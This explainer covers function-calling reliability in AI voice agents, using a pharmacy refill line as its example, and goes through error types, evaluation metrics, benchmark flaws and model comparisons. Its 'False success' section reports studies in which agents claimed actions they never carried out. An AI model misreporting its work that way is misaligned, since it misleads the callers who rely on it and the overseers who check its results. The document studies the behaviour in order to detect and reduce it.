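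Six of the 11 agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so stronger models may do better. A language model graded the phone calls, and Meyer and colleagues did not compare its grades with human grades. They work for Veris AI, which makes the simulation platform used in the test.

### Wrong functions and calls nobody asked for

An unrequested call often has an obvious trigger in the user's words. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), three fine-tuned models made 17, 11 and 6 unnecessary calls on 240 requests that needed none. In these errors, the request overlapped with the name or parameters of the available function. For example, one model called `lawsuit_search` when asked to "Find out about traffic laws in Texas".

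On the prescription line, `change_prescription` could have the same problem. If a caller asks whether she can change her pickup time, the model might call the function because she used the word "change". The function takes no arguments that might reveal the mistake, and the backend will accept the call because the confirm state permits it. If this happens often, the designer can rename the function `choose_different_medicine` and replay the same turns.

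Some wrong function calls are easy to catch because the function doesn't exist. Models in *CostBench* sometimes shortened a long name such as `Attraction_Finish_from_Step1_3Steps` to `Attraction_Finish`. Strict mode prevents this, and the backend's state check would reject the call anyway. Confusion between two permitted functions is harder to detect. If the caller rejects lisinopril and the model calls `finish_call` instead of `change_prescription`, the function call breaks no schema or state rule. The designer can flag any `finish_call` with no order on record and check whether the caller had declined to order.

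### Wrong and invented arguments

Models sometimes invent a value when they should ask for it. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* includes tasks in which the user leaves out a required detail. Qwen3-8B asked a question in 84% of these conversations, while xLAM-2-8b, the function-calling model that placed the duplicate share order, asked one in only 19.5%. In one example, a model used the placeholder `my_token` for the missing value. The benchmark's own grading often missed such errors because the user supplied the detail on the next turn and the final records were correct.

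When the prescription line's source check rejects a date of birth that the model made up, the rejection should not count toward the caller's three failed identity checks, because she hasn't given a wrong answer.

Invented values can look much more plausible than `my_token`. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. In an office task, models sometimes guessed a new employee's email address instead of looking it up. Six of the guesses left "capital" out of the company's domain name, an error that someone skimming the log could easily miss.

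A value can also be real and come from a permitted source, yet belong to the wrong record. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, asked models to carry out irreversible actions, such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, when two records fit the description. They varied what the search returned. This table shows how often the models went ahead without asking:

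| What the search returned | 36 earlier models | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| One record, with no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| One record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

When the search's count included a second record, the newest models opened that record every time and no longer acted. But when nothing in the search results indicated a second record, these models acted in at least 93% of runs, about as often as when only one record existed.

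The effect of a false claim by the user depended on what the claim was about. In some tasks, the user asked the model to delete a folder and said it was empty, but the folder's record showed one item. The earlier models went ahead in 28% of these runs, compared with 67% when the user made no claim, so the claim seems to have led them to check. But when the user said there was only one matching reservation and the search returned two, the claim raised the share of runs in which they went ahead from 65% to 78%. The newest models never acted on a false claim that a record was empty.

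Zhao and colleagues also added a second customer with the same name and postal code to a retail benchmark. When the lookup returned that customer first, 13 earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest did so in about a fifth. A revised lookup required the user's street and returned an account only if the street matched. When users knew their street, the earlier models never changed the wrong account and completed as many tasks as they had with one matching customer.

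The prescription line has the same weakness if `check_identity` returns the first patient with a given name and date of birth. When two patients match, it should require another detail and check it in the backend. `list_prescriptions` should return every entry. If a caller has lisinopril in two strengths and only one is returned, even a very good model will probably select it without asking.

### Repeated and malformed calls

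The idempotency keys described earlier can stop a repeated call from placing a second order, and the call ids help show why the call was repeated. If both copies have the same id, the software delivered one call twice. If the ids differ, the model wrote the call again, perhaps because the first result was missing from its context, was empty or didn't make clear that the action had succeeded.

Repeated lookups change no records but leave the caller waiting in silence. One model (see the section on choosing a model) repeated the same query 254 times. The backend should therefore limit how many times the model can call each function during one visit to a state.

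*Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) gives examples of malformed calls. In one, the model writes the key `Parameter` where the format requires `arguments`. In another, the call is correct, but the model adds a sentence announcing it. Whether these errors break the system depends on the parser. Malformed calls can result from the model's training, the chat template, the parser or token limits, as described in the previous sections.

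An empty `tool_calls` field may mean that the parser missed a call, so the designer should read the raw output. If it contains only a promise such as "I'll record that now", the model didn't write a call, and a different parser won't help.

### False success

The caller has little chance of noticing a false success, because the reply is what she hoped to hear. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) draws on 6,623 failures that users of AI agents described on Reddit. In 10.3% of them, the agent reported an action it had never taken. That share does not measure how common the failure is, since people choose what to post. In a separate survey, the kinds of failure that 73 experienced users rated most serious were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

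Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* measured how often models report an action as done in conversations that failed. The study used 9,876 published runs of eight model families on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark that grades the final records. In 36% of the 1,730 failed runs, the model's closing message reported the action as done. In another 44%, the model admitted the problem, asked to proceed or passed the user to a person. The rest were ambiguous. The study used fixed phrases to label the messages, and its labels agreed with human labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

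False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated user could also check the state of the system. That check may explain the difference, but Advani could not rule out other causes because only one domain included it. A caller on the prescription line can't see the pharmacy's records, so the line is closer to the airline and retail tasks. Across models, false successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often inferred that an action must have worked instead of checking.

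In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments, some agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so their reports can be measured without interpreting their wording. Among 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent recorded "success" in 75.8%. The models were old ones such as GPT-4o, so this rate is weak evidence about current models.

The language models that judged transcripts in the study were poor detectors because they gave credit for confident closing messages and rated honest failures as more of a failure than false successes. Giving them the full task requirements did not help. If a team reviewed the 10% of its conversations that the best judge ranked as most suspect, it would find 13% of the false successes. With a simple classifier based on the words in the conversation, it would find 72%, although half of the flagged conversations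 would be false alarms. The classifier did much worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and used it on retail ones, or the reverse. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain recovered most of the loss, so a pharmacy would need to label some of its own conversations. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better.

Baek and colleagues had more success with a judge that read the tool calls and answered specific yes-or-no questions written for each task. In one run, a model sent a welcome email saying that the employee handbook was attached, and the judge detected that the call contained no attachment. The researchers say it could generally identify such cases, but they give no detection rate. The narrower questions may explain the better result.

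Meyer and colleagues also compared what agents said with the tool calls they made in the 3,300 phone calls to the bank. Among 1,290 failed criteria, they found at least 27 explicit mismatches, spread across 10 of the 11 agents. In 14 of these, no tool evidence supported the agent's claim. One agent told the caller that it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one, but it had only requested the new card. The count is conservative because it includes only mismatches that the judge's written explanation explicitly described, so it isn't comparable with Advani's rates.

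Recent systems still make false claims of success. In *RUIBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots, 82% of Claude Code's failed runs and 71% of Codex's ended with a claim that the task was complete. In most of these cases, the agent hadn't looked at the scene again before making the claim. Telling the agent when an individual action had failed only lowered the share of failed runs with a false claim from 87.5% to 81.2%. Explicit errors helped much more in the lookup experiment by Sethi and colleagues. But an error message can't help when every action succeeds and the task still fails. On the prescription line, `select_prescription` and `submit_refill` may both return "ok" for the wrong medicine. The result of `submit_refill` should therefore include the medicine and quantity from the stored order, and the backend should compare them with what it read back to the caller.

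### From symptom to first test

| Symptom | Likely cause | First test |
|---|---|---|
| The caller has to repeat her request | Indirect or formal wording led to a missed call | Replay the turn with the request in plain words |
| The model asks for something she has already said | Instructions about collecting and reusing details conflict | Replace them with one conditional instruction and replay |
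| Only one of her two medicines is ordered | The model stopped after the first item | Compare the medicines she named with the orders on record |
| An action comes before a required step | Only the prompt contains the rule | Send the call directly to the backend, which should refuse it |
| A question from her changes the state | A forced call, or a function name that overlaps with her words | Check the call setting, then rename the function and replay |
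| An argument has no source | The model filled a gap instead of asking | Remove that detail from a test conversation and see whether the model asks |
| The call is valid but for the wrong person or medicine | The lookup hid a second match | Add a second matching record to the test data |
| The same call appears twice | Double delivery, or a result the model didn't receive or understand | Compare the call ids |
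| She hears function names or brackets | The wrong parser or chat template | Read the model's raw output |
| The reply reports a change that the records lack | A missed or rejected call, or a failure returned as "ok" | Read the last result the model received before that reply |

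## Measuring how often the calls are right

Replaying a turn can reveal the cause of one failure. To judge whether the prescription line is fit for use, its designer also needs to know how often calls fail. To measure this, someone first labels every turn in a set of test conversations with the call the model should make, if any. The designer then compares the labels with what the model did.

### Turns with a due call and turns without one

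Suppose the test has 200 conversations of 30 turns each. In every conversation, five turns require a call that moves the order forward. Four of these calls are transitions (`start_refill`, `identity_confirmed`, `select_prescription` and `finish_call`). The fifth is `submit_refill`, a data function that matters enough to count with them. On the other 25 turns, the caller asks a question, hesitates or spells her surname, and none of the five calls is due. These are invented results for a good model:

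| Turns | Correct call | False call | No call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with a call due | 980 | 0 | 20 |
| 5,000 with no call due | – | 25 | 4,975 |

Recall is the share of due calls that the model made, here 980 out of 1,000, or 98%. Missed calls lower recall. Precision is the share of the model's calls that were due, here 980 out of 1,005, or 97.5%. Premature and unrequested calls lower precision.

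A model can score well on either measure alone without being reliable. A model that made a call on every turn could reach 100% recall, but its precision would be only 17%. A model that made only one call in the whole test, and made it correctly, would have 100% precision. The share of correct turns is also a poor summary. The model in the table got 99.25% of turns right, but a model that never made any of the five calls would still get 83% right, even though no caller would get her tablets.

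Precision also depends on how talkative the test callers are. If they ask twice as many questions and the model's behaviour stays the same, the false calls double to 50 and precision falls to 95%. The designer should therefore also report the false-call rate, the share of turns where no call was due but the model made one anyway. In the table it is 25 out of 5,000, or 0.5%, and it would stay the same with more talkative callers.

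The labels need rules for a few awkward cases. If `change_prescription` is due and the model calls `finish_call`, the turn counts as both a missed call and a false one. A turn where the model calls `select_prescription` with the wrong id also counts as both. A late call remains due on every turn until the model makes it. Counting each of those turns as a miss could count one mistake ten times, so it is better to count one miss and record how many turns late the call was.

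Each function should also have its own figures, since an average can hide a rare but serious error. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) analysed how models went wrong on airline and retail tasks. Each additional deviation in an action that changes the records cut the odds of success by up to 92% in the airline tasks and up to 96% in retail. A 92% cut in the odds would lower an 80% chance of success to about 24%. On the prescription line, a false `submit_refill` deserves far more attention than a false `start_refill`.

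### From single turns to whole conversations

A caller experiences a whole conversation, and small error rates add up over 30 turns. With the rates above, and assuming that errors on different turns are independent, the calculation is:

```text
all five due calls made:           0.98^5   ≈ 0.904
no false call on 25 other turns:   0.995^25 ≈ 0.882
both:                              0.904 × 0.882 ≈ 0.80
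```

About one conversation in five would contain at least one wrong call, even though the model handles more than 99% of turns correctly. False calls would affect slightly more conversations than missed ones. Their rate is much lower, but they can happen on five times as many turns. For 99% of 30-turn conversations to have no errors, the model could make only about one error in 3,000 turns.

The independence assumption is wrong because errors tend to fall in the same conversations. A caller who mumbles or speaks indirectly makes every function call harder to get right. Suppose the model never misses a call with 90% of callers and misses 20% of calls with the rest. Its average recall is still 98%, but it makes all five due calls in 93% of conversations, not the 90% that independence would predict. One error can also lead to others, as when a missed `identity_confirmed` leaves the model with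 the wrong instructions. Both effects concentrate errors in fewer conversations, so the 80% estimate may be too low. But the model may do worse at turn 30 than in the short test conversations used to measure its rates, in which case 80% is too high.

The designer can avoid the assumption by counting clean conversations directly, though the turn-level figures still show which calls need work. A conversation with a wrong call can also end well if the backend rejects the call or makes a missing transition itself, so it makes sense to keep two counts. The number of conversations in which the model's own calls were all correct is better for comparing models and prompts. The number that ended correctly after the backend's checks is better for deciding whether the line can open.

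### Success once and success every time

Language models can respond differently to the same conversation, even with random sampling turned off. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, to zero for every model that supported it. Outcomes still varied between runs. They attribute such variation to causes like rounding in the servers' arithmetic, which can change with server load. A designer therefore has to run each test conversation several times.

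Researchers summarise repeated runs with two measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits tasks such as writing code, where someone can try several versions and keep the one that works. Pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. The pharmacy needs pass^k because each caller gets one attempt, and the hundredth caller who wants lisinopril should get the same service as the first.

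To estimate pass^k for one task, the designer runs it n times and counts the successes, c. There are C(n,k) ways to choose k of the n runs, and C(c,k) of those choices contain only successes. The estimate is the ratio of the two:

```text
pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)
pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

n = 8 runs, c = 6 successes, k = 4:
pass^4 = C(6,4) / C(8,4) = 15 / 70 ≈ 21%
pass@4 = 1 − 0 / 70 = 100%
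```

The same eight runs give 21% if all four sampled runs must succeed, or 100% if only one must. The second figure, pass@4, is 100% because only two of the eight runs failed, so any four include at least two successes.

The ratio is correct on average over many tests, though it is still a rough estimate with only eight runs. Benchmarks average it over many tasks. Raising the 75% success rate to the fourth power instead gives 32%. Over many tests, this method gives results that are too high on average, because overestimating the success rate by a certain amount raises the fourth power more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

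That average depends on how the failures are spread across conversations. Two versions of the line could both succeed in 75% of attempts but have different pass^4 scores. If the first always succeeds on three quarters of the test conversations and always fails the rest, its pass^4 is 75%. If the second has a 75% chance of success on every conversation, its pass^4 is 32%. The first is much easier to fix, because the designer can read the conversations that always fail and look for what they have in common.

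### What 300 correct turns can show

Suppose a model makes no errors on 300 turns. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The result is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below about 1%, but it can't distinguish 0.5% from zero. (As a quick rule, when a test finds no errors, the true rate could be as high as 3 divided by the number of trials, at 95% confidence.) At an error rate of 1%, only 74% of 30-turn conversations would be free of errors, so a model with a perfect score on 300 turns could still make a wrong call in about one in four such conversations.

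The evidence for recall is even weaker. If five turns in 30 have a due call, the 300 turns include only 50 due calls, and a model that makes all 50 could still have a true recall of 94%.

These limits also assume 300 independent trials. If the 300 turns are ten runs of one 30-turn script, they contain only 30 different situations and five different due calls. The caller says "the blood pressure one" ten times. If the model understands that phrase once, it will probably understand it every time, so the other nine runs don't show whether it would understand a caller who asks for "the little white ones". If the model's behaviour never varies, ten runs give no more information than one, and the error rate could be as high as 10%. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how consistent the model is on that script.

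To show with the same confidence that 99% of conversations have no wrong function calls, the designer would need to test about 300 different conversations and find no wrong function calls in any of them. The test conversations should resemble the ones the pharmacy will have with callers, because the calculation treats them as a random sample of those conversations.

Rewording existing scripts is an easy way to add variety. Rabanser and colleagues had a model reword each task five ways without changing its meaning, using typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments to imitate real users. They also renamed fields and changed date formats in the tool results, and made some tool calls fail. Most models still performed well with the faults and changed formats, but the effect of rewording varied widely between models. For the prescription line, running ten wordings of one request once each would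 generally reveal more than running one wording ten times.

### Three ways to decide whether a call was right

A program can compare the model's calls with a list of expected calls, or compare the final records with the records a correct conversation would leave. A second language model can also read the conversation and judge it. Each method detects different faults:

| Event on the prescription line | Matching expected calls | Comparing final records | Model as judge |
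|---|---|---|---|
| `identity_confirmed` comes two turns late, and the order is correct | Detects it and shows the turn | Misses it | May notice the repeated question |
| The model requests `list_prescriptions` before the identity check | Detects it | Misses it, because reading changes no record | Can detect it if asked |
| The model orders metformin instead of lisinopril | Detects it | Detects it | May miss it |
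| The model tells the caller which identity detail was wrong | Misses it | Misses it | Can detect it if asked |
| The model looks up the list twice, then orders correctly | May count it as an error | Accepts it | Probably accepts it |

BFCL uses the first method for its single-turn tests. It parses the call and checks the function's name, then whether the required arguments are present, then whether each value is among the accepted answers. Some tests offer only functions that don't fit the request, so the correct response is to make no call. In the multi-turn tests, where several sequences of calls may be acceptable, BFCL also checks the state of the simulated system after each turn.

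Matching works well for a staged conversation because a transition has few acceptable forms. The designer should still convert dates to one format before comparing them, and leave harmless lookups out of the comparison. Partial scores also need care. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) reports the fraction of expected actions that a model carried out, so a model that applies for one of three required credit cards scores one third. As the paper points out, this score ignores actions that the model should not have taken, so it measures recall but not precision.

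τ-bench, which Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, launched in June 2024, compares final records, as ThinkingBox does for most of its tasks. Each τ-bench task has a simulated customer with a goal, a database and a set of policy rules, and any route to the right records counts as a success. The method catches extra changes as well as missing ones, and it catches an error of order when the order affects the outcome. In one of Shi and colleagues' tasks, a bank customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise her credit limit. The bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending, so a model that handles the requests in the order she made them leaves the wrong records.

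But many sequencing errors don't show up in the final records. If the model skips the identity check and then orders the right medicine for a caller who happens to be genuine, the final records will be correct. The prescription line therefore needs call matching to check the transitions and a comparison of records to check the medicine order.

An LLM judge is useful for checking what the model says. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to check customer-service conversations for rule breaches, such as opening an account without proper identification or giving in to an emotional appeal. The judge had to quote the evidence for each breach and rate its severity. Its instructions also listed behaviour that looks like a breach but isn't, such as refusing a cancellation that the policy forbids. They still list the judge's reliability as a limitation of their study.

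A fairly accurate judge can give a badly wrong rate when the fault is rare. Suppose 2% of the line's replies contain a false claim, and the judge detects 90% of them but flags 5% of the good replies. Out of 1,000 replies, it will flag 18 false claims and 49 good replies. The apparent rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and only about a quarter of the flags are correct. The designer should have people label a few hundred replies and calculate the judge's precision and recall before using its figures.

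### Scripted callers and simulated callers

In a scripted test, the caller's lines are fixed in advance. Every model gets the same lines, which makes comparisons easy, and the function call it should make at each turn is known. But if the model departs from the script, for example by asking for the date of birth a second time when the next scripted line is "Yes, order it", the rest of the test no longer makes sense.

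One solution is to test each turn separately. Before every turn, the software replaces the conversation so far with a correct version, so a mistake on turn 6 can't affect the result for turn 7. However, this hides how the model behaves after its own mistakes. Keeping the model's own replies in the history shows that behavior, but some turns then don't fit the conversation. A designer can use the first method to find unreliable calls and the second to check whole conversations.

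A simulated caller, played by a second language model, can answer whatever the system asks. τ-bench used one from the start. τ²-bench, released in June 2025 according to Barres, one of its developers, also lets the simulated user take actions, such as restarting a phone when told to. The simulated users in τ-Knowledge follow conditional rules at the points that matter for grading. For example, if the model freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, she says that one of them has turned up in a jacket pocket. The simulator improvises the rest of the dialogue.

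Simulated users also make mistakes. Two people with customer-service expertise checked 194 conversations for Shi and colleagues and found four (2%) in which the simulated user made an error that could have caused a correct system to fail, such as inventing an identity detail. Such errors lower pass^k more as k increases. If each one caused a failure, a flawless system would have a pass^4 of about 92%.

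Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulated users lack much of the variety of real users, such as colloquial or ungrammatical speech. A pharmacy could partly fix this by basing its simulated callers' instructions on recordings of real calls, with the patients' consent.

Text tests also miss problems that occur on phone calls. *𝜏³-Bench*, Sierra's March 2026 announcement of the benchmark's third version, describes voice tests with accents, background noise, poor connections and callers who interrupt. Text models that didn't reason before replying completed about 54% of the tasks, while voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% under realistic conditions. Identifying callers was the main bottleneck, because a misheard name or email address made every later step fail. Barres has since written that voice agents closed most of their gap with non-reasoning text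 models in about eight months. The prescription line also identifies callers by what they say, so some of its tests should use recorded or synthetic speech that passes through the same speech recognition as a real call.

### Errors in the tests

A benchmark's labels can be wrong too. Cuadron and colleagues found faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, so a model could follow the airline's policy and still fail. When Rabanser and colleagues analyzed only the other 26 tasks, accuracy rose significantly for all the models. The models' confidence in their answers also matched their accuracy more closely, since a model that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

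τ³-bench corrected these tasks and others. Sierra credits Amazon's audit and suggestions from users of the benchmark, including several from Anthropic. Sierra's *τ-Bench*, the page that accompanies the software, counts more than 75 fixes. They removed incorrect expected actions, clarified ambiguous instructions, dropped constraints that no model could meet and told the simulated user what to do in situations the original tasks had overlooked. Scores from before and after these changes are not directly comparable.

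Faulty tasks may distort the level of the scores more than the ranking. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports an audit of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that work through a command line. The audit found faults in 28 of 89 tasks. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points but barely changed the order of the 19 agents. A designer can therefore tolerate some bad labels when choosing the better of two models, but not when promising a certain success rate. In that case, the designer should read every failed test conversation to check whether the model or the label was wrong. It's also worth reading a sample of the passed ones, since a label can be too lenient.

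### What repeated tests have found

When τ-bench appeared in 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of retail tasks and 35% of airline tasks on a single attempt. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks was only about 25%. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* reports that current models routinely exceed 80% on a single attempt at the older airline, retail and telecom tasks. AIMS's *tau2-bench*, an entry in a Stanford collection of test results, marks that version of the benchmark as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models.

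τ-Knowledge is much harder. A model has to help customers of an invented bank using about 700 documents, and it learns of many of its tools only by finding them there. A task takes an average of 9.5 tool calls and as many as 33. These are some of the results:

| Model | How it got the documents | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, March 2026 | Searching files with shell commands | 25.5% | 9.3% |
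| GPT-5.2, March 2026 | Searching by similarity of meaning | 24.7% | 13.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, March 2026 | Received the relevant ones directly | 39.7% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.5, later update | Choosing among several search methods | 37.4% | 20.6% |

Sierra reports that the best pass^1 rose from 25.5% to 37.4% and that pass^4 more than doubled, from 9.3% to 20.6%. The pass^4 comparison somewhat overstates the gain, because the 9.3% comes from the setup with the best pass^1 in March, and another setup with the same model had already reached 13.4%. The later test also gave the models more ways to search. On a set of 97 tasks, the three pass^4 figures correspond to 9, 13 and 20 tasks solved every time. That is still a clear improvement in a few months, and newer models may have improved further.

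The table also shows that failures are spread unevenly across tasks. If GPT-5.5 had the same 37.4% chance of solving every task, its pass^4 would be 2%. The actual figure is ten times higher because the model solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. The prescription line gives the model its instructions and functions directly, so its success rate should be much higher than any in the table. That may still not make the model reliable, because Claude Opus 4.5 was unreliable even with exactly the right documents.

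Some of the remaining failures are problems of precision. Sierra observed that many models carry out the expected actions correctly and then add something the customer never asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute in addition to ordering a replacement card.

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton, looked at repeatability over a longer period. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 26 sound airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks, with five runs per task. For each task, they calculated consistency from p, the share of runs that succeeded:

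```text
consistency = (2p − 1)^2

5 of 5 runs succeed:  1
4 of 5:               0.36
3 of 5:               0.04
0 of 5:               1
```

They found that accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. Overall reliability combines measures of consistency, robustness and how well a model predicts its own success. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and very little on GAIA.

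Among the study's results pages for the airline tasks, *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 20.5% and a consistency of 0.761 for a model from early 2024. *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 60.3% and 0.795, and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5% and 0.829. Accuracy nearly quadrupled from the first model to the last, but consistency rose by only 0.068, a difference that a few of the 26 tasks could account for.

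However, a model that always fails gets a perfect score on this measure. Claude 3 Haiku scored fairly high partly because it failed many tasks every time. If a model goes from always failing to succeeding in four runs out of five, it becomes far more useful, but its consistency falls from 1 to 0.36. The finding that consistency lagged behind accuracy is therefore compatible with large gains in pass^k, like those on τ-Knowledge. For the prescription line, pass^k is the better measure because it counts only repeated success.

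Consistency is worth checking even when two models have similar accuracy. According to *Key Findings*, the study's own summary, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task and doesn't always choose the same one. The pharmacy can't assume that the bigger or more accurate of two models is also more consistent, so it has to run both on its own conversations several times.

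## Choosing between proprietary and open-weight models

The owner of a proprietary model runs it and maintains the chat template, the parser and any constraints on the output. Whoever hosts an open-weight model has to do that work, but the pharmacy can run the model on its own servers, so that patients' details never leave them, or move to a faster host without changing models. It can also keep the version it has tested. Daily warns that companies change their serving software, and sometimes a model's weights, without changing the model's name. Proprietary versions can also be short-lived. Alibaba released one in September 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* already marks it as deprecated and suggests its successor.

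These advantages would matter little if open-weight models made function calls less reliably. Daily's benchmark for voice agents tests proprietary and open-weight models on the same conversation.

### Daily's 30-turn benchmark

The model acts as a voice assistant for a conference. Its system prompt explains how to answer general questions and which ones to deflect. The context includes about 12,000 tokens of background information. The model has about half a dozen functions, including one that submits a dietary request and one that ends the session. It receives 30 user messages, enough for a conversation of five to ten minutes. The messages come in the same order whatever the model replies, and every model gets the same prompt.

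Afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 compares each turn with an ideal reply. It judges separately whether the tested model made the right call, whether it answered the user or moved the task forward, and whether it got its facts right. If no call is due, the turn passes on tool use as long as the model makes none. A call's arguments can be worded differently as long as the meaning is right, but session ids must match exactly. If a call comes one turn late, the first turn fails and the second passes.

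kwindla's *Multi-Turn Eval*, the public repository that holds the benchmark's code, gives results from spring 2026. Most models went through the conversation ten times, for a total of 300 turns. These are 12 of the 27 text results:

| Model | Weights | Turns with correct tool use, out of 300 | Median time to first token | Time that 5% of replies exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Proprietary | 300 | 0.85 s | 4.13 s |
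| Gemini 3 Flash | Proprietary | 300 | 1.11 s | 1.60 s |
| GLM-5 | Open | 299 | 0.84 s | 0.87 s |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | Open | 298 | 1.44 s | 1.67 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Proprietary | 298 | 0.64 s | 1.62 s |
| Nemotron 3 Super, with limited reasoning | Open | 297 | 0.69 s | 1.21 s |
| GPT-4.1 | Proprietary | 289 | 0.54 s | 1.77 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B, with reasoning | Open | 288 | 0.78 s | 0.91 s |
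| GPT-5.4 | Proprietary | 280 | 0.65 s | 0.97 s |
| gpt-oss-120b, hosted by Groq | Open | 272 | 0.10 s | 0.22 s |
| GPT-5.2 | Proprietary | 270 | 0.62 s | 1.17 s |
| GPT-4o-mini | Proprietary | 269 | 0.55 s | 1.95 s |

Open-weight models appear at nearly every level of the table. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, made one tool error in 300 turns, and Qwen3.5-27B made two when it reasoned before replying. Both did better than GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2.

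However, small gaps between models mean little. Every run uses the same script, so a model that failed the same awkward turn each time would lose ten points, which is the gap between GLM-5 and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's overall score, which requires all three judgements to be favourable, was 94.9% in Daily's announcement and is 96.3% in the repository. The tool-use score combines turns that require a call with turns that don't, so it can't show whether a model misses calls or makes calls it shouldn't.

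The fixed script makes the test harder than a real conversation in some ways. Daily also uses models in production that score below 95% on this test, and it tunes its prompts to each model there. Most models in the table now have successors, so the results are more useful for learning what affects reliability than for picking a model.

### Size, reasoning and speed

The repository includes several pairs of results for closely related models or settings:

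| Comparison | Correct tool use, first | Correct tool use, second |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B without and with reasoning | 89.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B without and with reasoning | 94.3% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.4, then GPT-5.4 set to low reasoning | 93.3% | 97.0% |
| GLM-5 without and with reasoning | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o | 89.7% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 96.3% |
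| Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-27B, both without reasoning | 89.7% | 94.3% |

Choosing a larger model or turning on reasoning raised the score by 4 to 11 percentage points, except for GLM-5, which had almost no room to improve. The best open-weight model was only 0.3 points behind the best proprietary ones. A pharmacy that rejected open-weight models after trying a small one without reasoning would be blaming open weights for errors caused by the model's size or lack of reasoning.

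The repository's rule of thumb is that a median time to first token above about 0.7 seconds is too slow for most voice agents. This limit excludes both models with perfect tool use. The most accurate models within it are Claude Haiku 4.5, which is proprietary, and Nemotron 3 Super, which has open weights. Their scores differ by one turn.

The median delay alone can mislead a designer. One reply in 20 from Claude Haiku 4.5 took more than 1.6 seconds to begin, while GLM-5 had a slower median but almost never took much longer than that. Speed also depends on the host. On Groq's service, gpt-oss-120b began its replies in a tenth of a second, but it might be much slower on another host.

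The times for reasoning models were probably measured to the first token of reasoning, which a caller never hears. Turning reasoning on left GLM-5's median at 0.84 seconds and Qwen3.5-4B's at about 0.78, although both models then had more to write before answering. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, also measures the time to the first token of the answer. Its *Qwen3.8 27B* lists about 119 seconds for that newer model at maximum reasoning. The pharmacy should therefore measure the time until the caller hears the first word.

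### Current standings

Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* runs the document-heavy bank tasks from τ-Knowledge. These were the top scores on 1 December 2026:

| Model | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | Open | 51.3% |
| Grok 4.6, high reasoning | Proprietary | 50.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, maximum reasoning | Proprietary | 50.5% |

The differences are too small to rank the three models, since each of the 97 tasks is worth about one percentage point. Still, the results show that an open-weight model can match the best proprietary ones on this benchmark.

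The pharmacy could not easily use the leading model, though. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that it has 2.4 trillion parameters, too many for most teams to run themselves. The downloadable version also accepts only text and lacks the full million-token context of Alibaba's own service. The model uses its highest reasoning setting by default. The later proprietary revision takes about 106 seconds to begin an answer. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* reports that Qwen3.8 Max needs 64 steps per task on a benchmark of office work, up from 14 for the previous version. For telephone calls, the pharmacy would have to reduce the reasoning or turn it off, and the model might then score well below 51.3%.

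Artificial Analysis removed τ³-Banking from its main index in September 2026, so the τ³-Banking standings may omit some of the newest models. Its replacement, AutomationBench-AA, has 657 tasks across simulated business applications and gives partial credit for each completed objective. At launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% and the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 62.2%. GPT-6 Astra completed every objective without breaking a rule in only 41.6% of the tasks, a measure closer to what a caller would count as success.

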